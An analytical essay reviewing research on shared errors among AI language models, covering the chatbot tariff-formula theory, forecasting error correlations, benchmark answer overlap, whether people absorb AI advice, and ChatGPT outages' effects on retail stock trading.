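The case for a common source was weaker in a better-known episode. On April 2, 2025, President Trump announced "reciprocal" tariffs on imports from most of the world, with a different rate for many countries. Confino (2025), in *Trump's tariff numbers appear to have been calculated*, reported that one simple formula worked for every country on the list. It divides the US trade deficit with a country by US imports from that country, then halves the result. In 2024, the United States imported about $606 billion of goods from the European Union and had a deficit of about $236 billion. The deficit was 39 percent of imports, and the EU's tariff was about half that, at 20 percent.

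The Office of the US Trade Representative published a more impressive-looking version of the formula with two additional terms, ε for how strongly imports respond to prices and φ for how strongly prices respond to tariffs. But the office had set ε at 4 and φ at 0.25, according to Axios' *How to read the White House's tariff formula* (2025). Their product is 1, so they have no effect on the result.

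X users then noticed that chatbots would suggest much the same rule. Fortune (2025) quotes the technology site The Verge as reporting that ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok all gave versions of it when people asked for an "easy" way to solve trade deficits and put the United States on an even playing field. The Verge tried this itself and got similar results. The chatbots' rule divided the deficit by the other country's exports to the United States, which are the same goods as US imports from that country. Fortune called the use of AI the best guess so far about where the tariff formula came from. Dawn's *Trump's new tariff math looks a lot like ChatGPT's* (2025) went further and stated that the rates had been decided on the basis of the chatbots' calculation.

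The match is weak evidence that a chatbot was involved because the formula is an obvious one. Someone who wants a quick rule based on trade deficits needs to allow for the size of each trading relationship, and dividing by imports is a natural way to do it. The prompt also asked for something easy. Suppose that a chatbot would give the formula roughly 90 percent of the time and that an official working without one would arrive at it about half the time. The match then multiplies the odds that a chatbot was involved by 1.8, which would raise an initial estimate of 20 percent to about 31 percent. The evidence is weaker still because people ran these tests after the announcement, when a chatbot that could search the web might have found the formula in the news.

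The four chatbots' agreement shows that the rule is a typical chatbot answer, but it doesn't make the case four times as strong, because the models may all have learned the rule from the same human writing. Newsquawk's *US President Trump reportedly personally selected the formula for determining country-specific tariffs* reproduces a post by a *Washington Post* reporter, who wrote that the formula strongly resembled methods that Trump's trade adviser Peter Navarro had already backed in public. If so, Navarro's ideas could have influenced both the White House and the text the models learned from.

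Accounts of how the administration chose the formula don't mention a chatbot, though they disagree on other points. According to the *Post* reporter's sources, Trump picked it from a menu of options after aides at several agencies had spent weeks on more sophisticated ones. A later book by Maggie Haberman and Jonathan Swan of the *New York Times* gives Navarro a larger role. According to the summary in *Trump finalized reciprocal tariff rates moments before announcement using back-of-envelope math* (Do, 2026), Trump and Navarro worked out the rates together shortly before the announcement. Trump had also told an aide to search Google for the rates other countries charged, because he distrusted the official figures.

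No senior official took credit for the formula. According to AEI, a Washington think tank, the chairman of the Council of Economic Advisers attributed it to "someone else in the administration", the director of the National Economic Council pointed to the Trade Representative, and the Treasury secretary denied any involvement. A staff member could have used a chatbot at some stage without any of them knowing, so these accounts make the theory less likely but don't rule it out.

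The Verge reported a match only with the simple ratio, but a match with the values assigned to the Greek letters would have been stronger evidence. AEI argued that the published formula makes the rates four times too high because φ should be close to 1, not 0.25. Few people would independently choose the formula's two values and make this mistake. If a chatbot had given them in half its replies before April 2, and only one official in a hundred would have chosen them without help, the match would multiply the odds of a chatbot's involvement by 50, raising the probability from 20 to 93 percent.

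## Forecasting: shared errors among models, and whether people absorb them

Forecasting questions are a better test of shared mistakes than the tariff formula, because a researcher can ask several models hundreds of them and compare every answer with what happened. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, did this with models from three companies and also looked for signs that people's forecasts had moved toward the models' after ChatGPT came out.

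### Three models and 568 questions

Spiro used 568 yes-or-no questions that resolved between 2019 and 2025 on Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received each question with its background text and gave a probability that the event would happen. A forecast's error is the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 70 percent has an error of −0.3 if the event happens and 0.7 if it doesn't.

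The errors of GPT-4o and Claude had a correlation of 0.82. The other two pairs had correlations of 0.75 and 0.74, for a mean of 0.77. All three models also overestimated how often events would happen, by between 7 and 14 percentage points on average. Spiro concludes that they function as "a single oracle with noise", equivalent to 1.3 independent models. The formula for the effective number of independent judgments gives about 1.2 for three models with a correlation of 0.77.

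Many of the questions had resolved before the models finished training, so the models may have learned some of the answers. Spiro excluded 154 questions on which all three models were right and more than 95 percent sure, and the mean correlation on the other 414 was 0.78. This filter is rough because it misses any answer that only one model had learned and removes questions that all three got right by good judgment.

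### How the outcome inflates the correlation

The figure of 0.77 is less striking than it looks, because every forecaster's error is calculated from the same outcome. Two people who know nothing and always say 50 percent have perfectly correlated errors, since both are off by −0.5 whenever an event happens and by 0.5 whenever it doesn't. Two ideal forecasters who make no mistakes and always give the true probability also have perfectly correlated errors.

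Suppose two people forecast each event by independently picking a random number between 0 and 1. If half the events happen, the outcome has a variance of 0.25, and each person's number has a variance of about 0.083. Each person's error has a variance equal to the sum, 0.333. The two errors have only the outcome in common, so their correlation is 0.25/0.333, or 0.75. This is almost as high as the correlation between the errors of Spiro's models.

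The same problem affects skilled forecasters. The usual measure of their accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared error, which is 0 for a perfect forecaster and 0.25 for someone who always says 50 percent. Suppose two forecasters have the same Brier score and rely on separate evidence. Suppose also that they are calibrated, meaning that events they call 70 percent likely happen 70 percent of the time. If a share b of all events happen, the covariance of their errors is the Brier score squared, divided by b(1 − b). Each error's variance is the Brier score itself, so:

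Error correlation = Brier score / (b(1 − b))

Spiro's three models had an average Brier score of 0.175. The table compares them with the imaginary forecasters, assuming that half the events happen.

| Two forecasters | Correlation of their errors |
|---|---|
| Both always say 50 percent | 1 |
| Both always give the true chance | 1 |
| Spiro's models (mean of three pairs) | 0.77 |
| Each picks a number at random | 0.75 |
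| Calibrated, with separate evidence and a Brier score of 0.175 | 0.70 |

The effective number of 1.2 correctly reflects how small the gain from averaging the three models would be. Spiro's figures imply that averaging the models would give a Brier score of about 0.150, compared with 0.161 for the best model, Claude. But by the same formula, three forecasters picking at random are also equivalent to 1.2 independent ones, so the number doesn't show that the models share mistakes.

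The figures also show how far apart the models' forecasts were, because subtracting one model's error from another's cancels the outcome and leaves the difference between their forecasts. For Spiro's three pairs, the typical (root-mean-square) difference works out at between 25 and 29 percentage points. Two forecasters picking at random would typically differ by 41 points. The models were closer, but a user who asked two of them would often have received noticeably different forecasts.

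For comparison, Spiro cites a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for the error correlation between human forecasters, from a 2014 paper on human crowds. Spiro did not calculate the correlation for individual Metaculus forecasters on the same questions. By the formula above, two calibrated people with separate evidence would need a Brier score of 0.075 or lower to have an error correlation of 0.3 or less. The combined forecast of the whole Metaculus community scored 0.084, which is worse. Overconfident people can have lower correlations, so the range is possible for yes-or-no questions, but the comparison is unlikely to be like for like.

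### Fairer measures

A fairer measure would remove the part of the correlation that comes from the outcome, for example by looking separately at events that happened and events that didn't. Among events that didn't happen, the outcome is always 0, so the errors of two random pickers would be uncorrelated. If two models still gave their highest probabilities to the same events, they would have something in common besides the outcome. This might not be a fault, since some events look likely to every sensible observer and then don't happen.

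Another way is to correlate the models' squared errors, which would also be unrelated if the models picked at random and half the events happened. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) used this measure on 15 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The questions came from Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, and 94 had resolved after every model's training data ended. On those 94, the plain average of the models had a Brier score of 0.313, worse than always saying 50 percent. A formula that weighted each model based on earlier questions scored 0.241. Models whose squared errors were less correlated with the others' tended to get more weight, while a model's own accuracy made almost no difference.

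This fits a point in the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) that a weaker forecaster with unrelated errors can add more to a group than a stronger one that repeats what the group already has. But a score of 0.241 is barely better than 0.25. A simpler formula, based only on the gap between Gemini Pro's forecast and Claude Haiku's, scored 0.243, and its forecasts can only fall between 27 and 73 percent. Some of the improvement may therefore come from caution rather than from combining models that make different mistakes.

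Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, used 529 Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up. These quantities are fixed, so the estimates avoid the randomness of future events. They collected 2.5 million answers from 15 models with downloadable weights and measured errors in powers of ten. Errors in single answers from two different models had a correlation of 0.59. At that correlation, 30 different models would be equivalent to about 1.65 independent ones.

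Ignorance can inflate this correlation too. All 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, so their answers tended toward roughly a million. Two models that always answered "a million" would have perfectly correlated errors, like the two people who always say 50 percent. Fortuna and Bertalanič therefore removed this trend statistically. The models' average errors on each question still had a correlation of 0.60 to 0.69, so the models seem to share mistakes that this trend doesn't explain. The cause could be similar training text, something about the questions, or errors in the answer key, though removing the 5.5 percent of questions with suspect answers made little difference. The models tested were small by current standards.

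### Choosing the same wrong answer

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models' multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two had chosen the same wrong option on questions both had answered wrongly.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong option | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
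| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Almost every pair of models agreed more often than chance would predict. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, coming from the same company added about 7 percentage points to a pair's agreement, and sharing an architecture added about 8. Accuracy mattered most on HELM. Kim and colleagues' estimates imply that two models of average accuracy chose the same wrong option about 60 percent of the time, and two models each one standard deviation more accurate did so about 74 percent. This held after allowing for which company had made them.

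More accurate models may give the same wrong answer more often simply because of which questions they still get wrong. Suppose two weak models both fail 30 ordinary questions and 10 trick questions. On the ordinary ones, they choose among three wrong options at random and agree on 10. On the trick questions, one wrong option is so tempting that they agree on 9, so they agree on 19 of their 40 shared errors, or 48 percent. Two strong models answer all the ordinary questions correctly and fail only the trick ones, where they also agree on 9, or 90 percent of their shared errors. Mistakes in the answer key have a similar effect, because accurate models will all give the correct answer and be marked wrong. The best models may also really be becoming more alike, since companies train them on similar text with similar methods.

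The chance figures of 33 and 13 percent are calculated as if all wrong options were equally tempting, which is rarely true of a well-written test. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one of 15 models was right, but a majority vote among them was right only 84.3 percent of the time, less often than the best single model (90.5 percent). Someone who polls several chatbots gets the wrong answer from the vote whether similar training or a tempting option caused the shared mistake.

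Shared mistakes also make models unreliable judges of one another. Kim and colleagues found that a model grading other models' answers overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer correct whenever it would have given the same one.

### Hard questions or shared blind spots

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, re-analyzed the same two leaderboards. (Nikhil Garg worked on both studies.) They used a method from educational testing, in which a model's chance of answering correctly depends on its ability and the question's difficulty. Two models can then fail the same questions simply because those questions are hard, just as two students from different schools may both fail the hardest exam question. Once Jo and colleagues allowed for difficulty, most of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative.

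This doesn't settle the matter, because shared mistakes are hardest to detect when all the available models make them. The method estimates a question's difficulty only from how many models get it wrong. If every model had learned the same false date from the same web page, the method would class the question as hard and find no excess agreement. Jo and colleagues demonstrated this by analyzing OpenAI's models alone. The correlations between them almost vanished, although these models probably have more in common than most. The correlations reappeared when the researchers added other companies' models, which disagreed with OpenAI's on some questions.

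Jo and colleagues could not say which explanation was right for HELM. In the Hugging Face data, however, the models formed two groups that corresponded more closely to who had developed them than to accuracy or skill in particular subjects. Jo and colleagues therefore concluded that some of the similarity between those models was real.

*Smart Alone, Blind Together* (Beaumaster and Schrater, October 2026) applied a similar correction to newer models. Five models read the opening rounds of 250 games of Hanabi, a card game in which players give each other hints, and had to work out which of two hinting conventions each player was following. The researchers then measured how often three copies of a model were all wrong about the same player.

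For Claude Opus 5.5, the most accurate of the five models, this happened 18.6 times as often as it would have if the copies' errors were independent. Difficulty and the model's overall accuracy explained most of this, a factor of 11.2, and left a further factor of 1.66 unexplained. The unexplained factor was smaller for less accurate models. It was 1.37 for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 1.19 for Sonnet 4.5, and the two least accurate models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini, had no unexplained excess. A team of different Claude models had almost none (1.02), so mixing models removed the errors peculiar to one model but not those that came from difficulty.

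Using a more accurate model also protected teams less than one might expect. On players who had received at least one hint, a single copy of GPT-5.4-mini was wrong 32 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for Opus 5.5. But the chance that three copies were all wrong fell only from 16 to 9 percent. If the errors had been independent, it would have fallen from 3.4 to 0.15 percent. Letting Opus 5.5 reason longer didn't help, although it used 13 times as many tokens per answer.

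Beaumaster and Schrater also provide a better human comparison than the range Spiro cites. They analyzed 6,608 people who forecast 497 questions for the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament. Three forecasters were all wrong 2.7 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent. Among the most accurate tenth, three forecasters were all wrong on 2.95 percent of questions, about 20 times the 0.15 percent expected with independent errors. Accurate people, like accurate models, tend to get the same hard questions wrong. The people and models had tasks too different to show which group shares errors more.

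### The Metaculus crowd after ChatGPT

The mistakes that models share harm human judgment only if people absorb them. Spiro tested whether people do, using 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after OpenAI launched ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. For each question, Spiro compared the last community forecast before November 1, 2022, with the first one after February 1, 2023, to see whether the forecast had moved toward the three models' later predictions.

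The crowd had moved slightly toward the models' forecasts (the correlation was 0.20). But those forecasts also pointed toward the eventual outcome, and a crowd that follows the news will move that way without AI. After allowing for the outcome, Spiro estimated that the crowd had closed 2.3 percent of its distance from the models' forecasts, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.36; 95 percent confidence interval, −2.7 to 7.3 percent).

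The test could easily have missed a fairly large effect. If the crowd had moved 2.3 percent of the distance towards the models' forecast, a study of this size would have had only about a 23 percent chance of detecting it. For an 80 percent chance, the crowd would have had to move 6.3 percent of the distance. If the community forecast were a simple average, about one forecaster in 16 would have had to replace their own forecast with the models' to move it that far. But the community forecast is a median that favours recent forecasts, so it may respond even less to a few people copying the models.

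The timing also weakens the test. The second forecast dates from as little as two months after ChatGPT's launch, when few people used it regularly. The models Spiro used didn't exist yet, and even GPT-4 came out only in March 2023. Anyone who asked ChatGPT that February got an older model's answer, which may have pointed in another direction.

Metaculus forecasters are also among the people least likely to defer to a chatbot. They have public track records, and their combined forecast had about half the squared error of the best of Spiro's models. Copying a model would usually have made that forecast worse. The result is therefore weak evidence about someone who has no idea whether interest rates will fall and asks a chatbot.

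Spiro also compared bias across five subjects. Before ChatGPT, the crowd overestimated the chance of events in much the same subjects as the models did, most of all in technology, and the two patterns had a correlation of 0.87. Afterwards, the correlation was −0.28. Spiro takes the earlier similarity as a sign that the models learned human biases from their training text, and the later figure as evidence that people did not absorb the models' errors.

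Both conclusions are shaky. The crowd and the models faced the same outcomes, so if fewer technology events happened than anyone had reason to expect, both would appear to have overestimated them. This matters a lot in small samples, and there were only 16 technology questions before ChatGPT and 8 after. Spiro also compared both periods with a single set of model biases. If Spiro calculated those biases from all 259 questions in the analysis, they mostly reflect the earlier period, which had 199 of the questions, and this would make the earlier crowd look more like the models. The change between the periods was not statistically significant.

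### How shared advice can help individuals and harm the average

People do absorb errors from one another. In the Good Judgment Project, according to Beaumaster and Schrater, forecasters with the same training were no more likely to be wrong together than forecasters with different training. But members of the same team, who could see each other's forecasts, were wrong together 15 percent more often than members of different teams. Teammates may have been alike to begin with, though, since the organizers may not have assigned them at random.

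In a 2011 experiment by Jan Lorenz and colleagues, participants estimated the answers to factual questions several times, and some saw other participants' estimates between rounds. The estimates converged without becoming more accurate, as Fortuna and Bertalanič summarize the result, but participants became more confident. Fortuna and Bertalanič found something similar when copies of a language model debated their answers. Three rounds of debate cut the disagreement within a team by 93 percent but left the copies' shared error unchanged.

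If everyone in a group moves halfway toward the group's average, the average stays the same, but the spread of opinion shrinks, so outsiders can't see how uncertain the group was. Advice from an AI assistant comes from outside the group, so it can move the average as well.

Suppose that 100 people estimate a quantity, each is typically off by 10, and their errors are independent. Each then consults an assistant that is typically off by 6 and moves 40 percent of the way toward its answer. That weight is realistic, since the 69 people in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) who revised numerical forecasts after seeing advice moved, on average, 38 to 41 percent of the way toward an AI's number.

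| Advice | Typical error of one person | Typical error of the average of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 1.0 |
| Same answer for everyone | 6.5 | 2.5 |
| A different assistant for each person, error correlation 0.6 | 6.5 | 2.0 |
| A different assistant for each person, independent errors | 6.5 | 0.6 |

Each person's typical error falls by about a third in all three cases with advice. But when everyone receives the same answer, the average becomes two and a half times less accurate. Using different assistants helps only a little if their errors are as correlated as those of the models in Fortuna and Bertalanič's study.

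The calculation assumes that people's own errors cancel out. If the whole crowd is too low by 8, an assistant that is too high by 6 brings the average to within 2.4 of the truth. Shared advice can therefore help a crowd that shares a mistake, provided the assistant doesn't make the same one.

*AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with 991 people in which both effects may have occurred. In November 2023, participants forecast six quantities, such as the number of migrants who would reach Europe by sea in December. One group had an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo, instructed to follow the methods of expert forecasters. Another had the same model, instructed to be overconfident and ignore how often similar things had happened before. The control group had an older, weaker model that gave no forecasts. When the researchers asked the biased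 assistant for its own forecasts, all six were too high, by 13 to 471 percent.

The table gives average errors, scaled so that different questions are comparable. The crowd's error is based on the median forecast in each group.

| | Control | Good assistant | Biased assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person's error, all six questions | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Crowd's error, all six questions | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
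| One person's error, without the Bitcoin question | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Crowd's error, without the Bitcoin question | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.28 |

On all six questions together, even the biased assistant helped both individuals and the crowd. But this result depends on one question, about the computing power of the Bitcoin network. Many people answered far too low, perhaps because they confused this figure with the price of a bitcoin, and the biased assistant's tendency to give high numbers happened to correct their mistake. On the other five questions, individuals with the biased assistant had 30 percent less error than those in the control group, but their crowd's error was nearly twice that of the control crowd.

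The calculation predicts this pattern for shared advice with a shared bias. The evidence is limited, because the researchers excluded the Bitcoin question only after seeing the data, and five questions are very few. Their description of the method also leaves some doubt about whether they measured the error of the median forecast or the median of people's errors. Schoenegger and colleagues conclude that the effect of AI help on a crowd's accuracy is unclear. Everyone in a group also used the same assistant, so the experiment can't show whether a variety of assistants would have protected the crowd.

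A more recent experiment compared shared errors with separate ones, though the errors were in other people's estimates, not in AI advice. In *Private Noise and Public Error in Collective Information Acquisition*, Salahshour, Bhargava and colleagues (2026) put 600 people into groups of four to estimate a room's temperature over 25 rounds. Each person saw an accurate thermometer but had been told it might be inaccurate. From the second round on, they also saw the others' previous estimates. In some groups, the software altered each estimate separately for each person who saw it. In others, it altered the estimate once and showed everyone the same wrong number. The alterations were the same size in both cases, at most 5 units on a scale from 50 to 250.

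Groups that saw the same wrong numbers spent more rounds clustered around a wrong temperature (p = 0.016). This happened because the shared alterations didn't cancel out, not because they gave one another's estimates more weight than the other groups did. Groups with separate alterations were sometimes better at abandoning a mistake than groups that saw the true estimates.

Disagreement among AI systems can also affect how people use their advice. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), people who saw predictions from three AIs usually became more accurate, whether or not the AIs agreed. When five AIs split almost evenly, people's accuracy didn't change significantly.

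Another option is to collect people's judgments before they see any advice and combine them with the AI's afterwards. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compares this with the usual arrangement, in which a person sees the AI's answer and then decides. In the independent version, a person and an AI each gave an answer, and a second person broke the tie if they disagreed. When the AI was wrong and contradicted their first choice, people who saw its advice rejected its answer 80 percent of the time, while the tiebreakers did so only 47 percent of the time. But the independent version was more accurate overall, because the AI was usually right and people who saw its advice often rejected its correct answers too.

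## ChatGPT outages and the behaviour of small investors

Schoenegger and colleagues could decide who in their experiment had an AI assistant. Researchers can't do that for a whole stock market, but ChatGPT sometimes becomes unavailable for an hour or two without warning. In *When ChatGPT Stops Talking*, Xiaoxue He (2026) used these outages to test whether ChatGPT makes retail investors (individuals who trade with their own money) act more alike. The paper concludes that it does, and that this makes the whole market less stable.

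### Trading with and without ChatGPT

OpenAI's incident records list 21 full outages in 2023 and 2024 that overlapped with US trading hours. They lasted about 100 minutes on average, ranging from 16 minutes to a whole trading day. Xiaoxue He divided each outage into five-minute intervals and compared them with the same clock times on the five previous trading days, leaving out days with another outage at that time. This removes lasting differences between companies and the usual patterns within a trading day. The data cover 2,340 US stocks and 1.56 million five-minute observations.

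Public trading records don't show who placed an order, so the study infers it from the price. US brokers usually send individuals' orders to trading firms that fill them away from the stock exchange, often at a fraction of a cent better than the public price. Someone who buys a share for $10.998 is therefore probably a retail investor.

During outages, retail investors traded 5.6 percent fewer shares and made 6.3 percent fewer trades, or about 61 per stock every five minutes instead of 65. This suggests that some of them use ChatGPT while they trade. As a check, Xiaoxue He looked at the day before each outage, when ChatGPT was working. Retail trades were also 3.6 percent lower that day, more than half the drop during outages. The earlier drop was not statistically significant, but it leaves some doubt about the size of the outages' effect.

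### How the study measured agreement

Finance researchers often infer disagreement from unusually heavy trading, because trading records don't include opinions and people who agree about what a share is worth have less reason to trade with one another. The study uses three such measures, and all three rose during ChatGPT outages. The first compares retail trading in a stock with trading across the market. The second compares that figure with its usual level for the same stock and time of day. The third compares retail trading in the stock with the amount its price changes would predict.

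The study also measures how closely stocks move together. It uses principal component analysis, which finds the single pattern of ups and downs that best fits many stocks at once. If every stock rose and fell in step, this pattern would explain all the variance in their returns. The study applies the same method to the balance between retail buying and selling.

To measure volatility, the study splits each stock's return into three parts. If the market rises by 1 percent, technology stocks by 1.5 percent and one technology company by 3 percent, the market part of that company's return is 1 percent, the industry part is 0.5 percent and the firm-specific part is 1.5 percent.

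| Measure | Change during outages |
|---|---|
| Variance in returns explained by one market-wide factor | from 17.0% to 11.4% |
| Variance in returns explained by one factor within an industry | from 20.8% to 14.1% |
| Variance in retail order balance explained by one market-wide factor | from 3.2% to 3.0% (not significant) |
| Variance in retail order balance explained by one factor within an industry | from 2.5% to 1.5% |
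| Market-level volatility | down 27.5% |
| Industry-level volatility | down 20.6% |
| Firm-specific volatility | down 12.1% |

Trading also became cheaper, with the effective spread narrowing by 4.4 percent. The effective spread measures the gap between the price a trader gets and the midpoint between the best public offers to buy and sell. Xiaoxue He thinks it narrowed because retail investors went back to trading against recent price moves. Buying when others are selling makes it easier for them to sell.

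### Why shared mistakes matter more in a market

The study's explanation comes from a theory of noise traders, investors who buy and sell for reasons unrelated to what a company is worth. In a 1991 paper on closed-end funds, Charles Lee, Andrei Shleifer and Richard Thaler argued that an investor can avoid most of the risk from such traders by holding many different shares, provided the traders' mistakes are unrelated across people and stocks. If the mistakes are correlated, diversifying doesn't remove the risk, and investors will want a higher return for bearing it.

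Noise in stock prices, like a crowd's errors, averages out less when it is correlated. If noise traders typically move the price of each of 100 stocks by 1 percent a day, an equal holding of all 100 typically moves by only 0.1 percent when the movements are independent, but by 0.33 percent when any two stocks have a correlation of 0.1. According to Xiaoxue He, ChatGPT makes independent noise correlated by giving many people similar readings of the news. Market-level volatility fell by a larger percentage than firm-specific volatility, which fits this account. But firm-specific volatility fell by more in absolute terms, because it was three times as high to begin with.

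### Overreaction and reversal

Investors who act alike may all have learned something true. The study tests this by looking at what happened to prices afterwards. If people sell because a company is worth less than they thought, the price should fall and stay down, whereas it should recover if they are overreacting.

On ordinary days, retail selling looked like overreaction. When retail investors sold more than they bought, prices fell slightly over the next 15 minutes but were higher three to five days later. The effect is small. After three days, a stock that retail investors had only sold would be roughly 0.2 percent higher than one with balanced orders. During outages, neither the initial fall nor the recovery appeared.

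Prices can also recover without any overreaction. Investors who sell to eager buyers provide a service, and the later price change may reflect what the buyers paid for it. Xiaoxue He therefore separated out selling that could be predicted from earlier orders or recent price changes. The reversal came from the remaining selling, which supports the overreaction explanation. The effect of outages was also weaker for companies with a lot of recent news, perhaps because ChatGPT's replies vary more when there is more to discuss.

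Price changes after retail selling differed between outages and ordinary days, but most of these differences are significant only at the 10 percent level, a weak standard. The results for buying also point the other way. On ordinary days, prices rose after retail buying and did not reverse within five days, as one would expect if the buyers were informed. During outages, heavy buying was followed by lower prices three days later. The paper's text mentions no significant effect of outages on buying, but its table includes this one, and the statistical evidence for it (t = −2.79) is stronger than for any of the matching results for total selling. ChatGPT may therefore have helped people choose what to buy, although one result out of seven time spans could be due to chance.

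### Other explanations for the results

Xiaoxue He had no access to anyone's prompts, ChatGPT's replies or individual trading accounts. The claim that ChatGPT made investors' beliefs more alike therefore rests on indirect measures, and each has another possible explanation.

The disagreement measures all compare retail trading with a benchmark, so they can rise when retail trading falls if the benchmark falls further. The market-wide benchmark seems to include trades by institutions such as investment funds, since the first measure is below zero in at least nine observations out of ten. If institutions cut back more than individuals during an outage, this measure would rise even if nobody's opinion had changed. The third measure has a similar problem, because prices moved less during outages, which lowered the predicted level of trading and made the remaining trading look unusually heavy.

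Retail orders provide a more direct test. If ChatGPT had been leading many people to buy or sell together, orders should have become less one-sided during outages, but there was no significant change. The market-wide factor in retail orders hardly changed either. The balance of orders did swing slightly more from one interval to the next during outages, which the paper treats as a sign that ChatGPT normally coordinates investors' trades. Some of that increase would happen anyway, because the balance varies more by chance when there are fewer trades.

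The drop from 17.0 to 11.4 percent in the one-factor share may come largely from the method. Even unrelated stocks seem to share a pattern over a short period, so the study subtracts the share that random data of the same length would produce. In short samples, this subtraction also removes some of the real shared movement. The outage figure loses more because each outage provides one day's data, while the comparison combines up to five days. If every pair of stocks had a correlation of 0.2 on every day, a standard approximation gives a one-factor share of about 12 percent for a 100-minute outage and about 16 percent for five comparison days. Most of the reported gap could therefore appear without any change in how stocks moved. Repeating the calculation for the day before each outage would reveal this problem, but the paper reports no such check for the one-factor share or for market-level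 volatility.

The finding that market-level volatility dropped has a different weakness, which is that it rests on only 21 outages, because all 2,340 stocks share the same market. Some of the comparison days were also very unusual. Those for the outage of March 20, 2023 were in the week after Silicon Valley Bank failed. Another outage lasted from 2 p.m. to 4 p.m. on December 26, 2024, when many people were on holiday. One of its comparison days was December 18, when the Federal Reserve made an interest-rate announcement at 2 p.m. and US stocks fell by about 3 percent. One version of the analysis drops outages close to major economic announcements, but it keeps both of these. Chance can also work in the other direction, since stocks fell by about 2 percent on the day of the longest outage. With so few outages, these chance effects may not cancel out.

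A 5.6 percent drop in retail trading also seems unlikely to remove more than a quarter of the market's volatility, because much of that volatility comes from economic news.

A market can become calmer when some investors trade less, even if their beliefs remain just as similar. Eaton, Green and colleagues (2022), in *Retail Trader Sophistication and Stock Market Quality*, studied outages at brokers. When the trading app Robinhood failed, volatility fell and trading became easier in stocks popular with retail investors. When traditional retail brokers failed, the opposite happened. Eaton and colleagues attribute the difference to herding by inexperienced investors. If ChatGPT outages mainly keep similar investors from trading, they could have the same effect as a Robinhood outage, even if those investors herd for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT.

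Fifteen of the 21 outages happened in 2023, when the free version of ChatGPT could not search the web, so most people who wanted its view of that morning's news had to paste the news in. ChatGPT now has far more users and can look up current information, so its influence on trading may have grown. But investors also have more assistants to choose from, which could make their information more varied. Xiaoxue He argues that the estimates are probably too low because some people will have switched to another assistant during outages. That is a fair point, but it doesn't correct for any coincidence between the outages and other events that affected trading.

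The study provides reasonable evidence that some investors trade less when ChatGPT is down, but much weaker evidence that ChatGPT makes them trade alike.

### Whether ChatGPT makes trading better informed

Cheng, Lin and Zhao had already used outages to reach a more favourable conclusion in *Does generative AI facilitate investor trading?* (2025). According to Chong's *Generative AI and the stock market*, they studied eight outages between February and August 2023. Trading volume fell, but only about half an hour after an outage began, which suggests that investors used ChatGPT for research rather than to place orders. The fall was larger for companies that had just released news. Chong puts the average drop at about 10 percent, while Lee's *Accounting for AI in the stock market* puts it at about 6 percent.

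Cheng and colleagues also found that prices moved less and that trades had less effect on prices during outages. These findings resemble Xiaoxue He's, but Cheng and colleagues attribute them to a loss of informed trading. Well-informed investors move prices by trading on information that prices don't yet reflect. Dealers who suspect they are trading with such investors protect themselves by widening the spread between their buying and selling prices, so spreads can narrow when informed investors leave. Lower volatility and narrower spreads therefore can't show whether the missing traders were well informed or overreacting.

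Long-run prices are a better guide, and Cheng and colleagues found that AI-assisted trading made them reflect companies' value more accurately. But this finding covers investors of all kinds. Xiaoxue He cites the paper as evidence that AI makes retail trading more informative, yet according to Chong, institutions' trading fell more than individuals' during the outages. That difference would also be enough by itself to raise the first disagreement measure.

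WashU Olin's *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (2025) reports work by Xiumin Martin and coauthors, who think ChatGPT is narrowing the information gap between professional investors and some individuals. According to Xiaoxue He, the same team found that retail trades became more closely aligned with AI readings of the news after ChatGPT became widely used. If investors all move toward a reading that is usually right, they become both better informed and more alike.

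Italy provides a longer test because its data protection authority forced ChatGPT offline there for about a month in spring 2023. *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (2025) found that financial analysts' forecasts became less accurate during the ban and that the gap between buying and selling prices (the spread) widened. Xiaoxue He found the opposite for spreads in the United States. Xiaoxue He also cites a study of individual trading accounts, which found that the ban left Italian investors with riskier portfolios of more closely related holdings, so ChatGPT may have been helping them to diversify.

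Qiang Cheng, who co-wrote the 2025 outage study, thinks the benefit may depend on how many people use the technology. In his interview with Lee, he said that prices had become more accurate while relatively few people were trading with ChatGPT's help. If nearly everyone relied on one tool, he said, there would "only be one voice in the market", and any mistake it made could send prices in the wrong direction. He added that large institutions use several tools. Using several has its own effects on trading. Cheng, Hu and Li (2026) found that trading volume, including retail volume, rises when language models disagree about a company.

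### Trading bots that keep running

Outages show only what happens when people briefly lose access to an assistant. They don't affect trading software already written with its help. *AIDA* (2026) demonstrates this by matching 5,868 outages at 30 AI providers with publicly recorded cryptocurrency trades on two networks, Ethereum and Base. It focuses on bots that profit from the order in which trades go through or from price differences between exchanges.

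When AI services failed, traders deployed less new trading code, but existing bots kept trading as usual. If many of those bots contained the same AI-written mistake, they would keep making it during an outage, so a comparison like Xiaoxue He's would find no change and miss the herding. This matters more as the number of bots grows. The number of Ethereum addresses trading on price differences quadrupled between late 2024 and the third quarter of 2026, though *AIDA* doesn't measure how similar their code is.

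### AI agents that herd less than people

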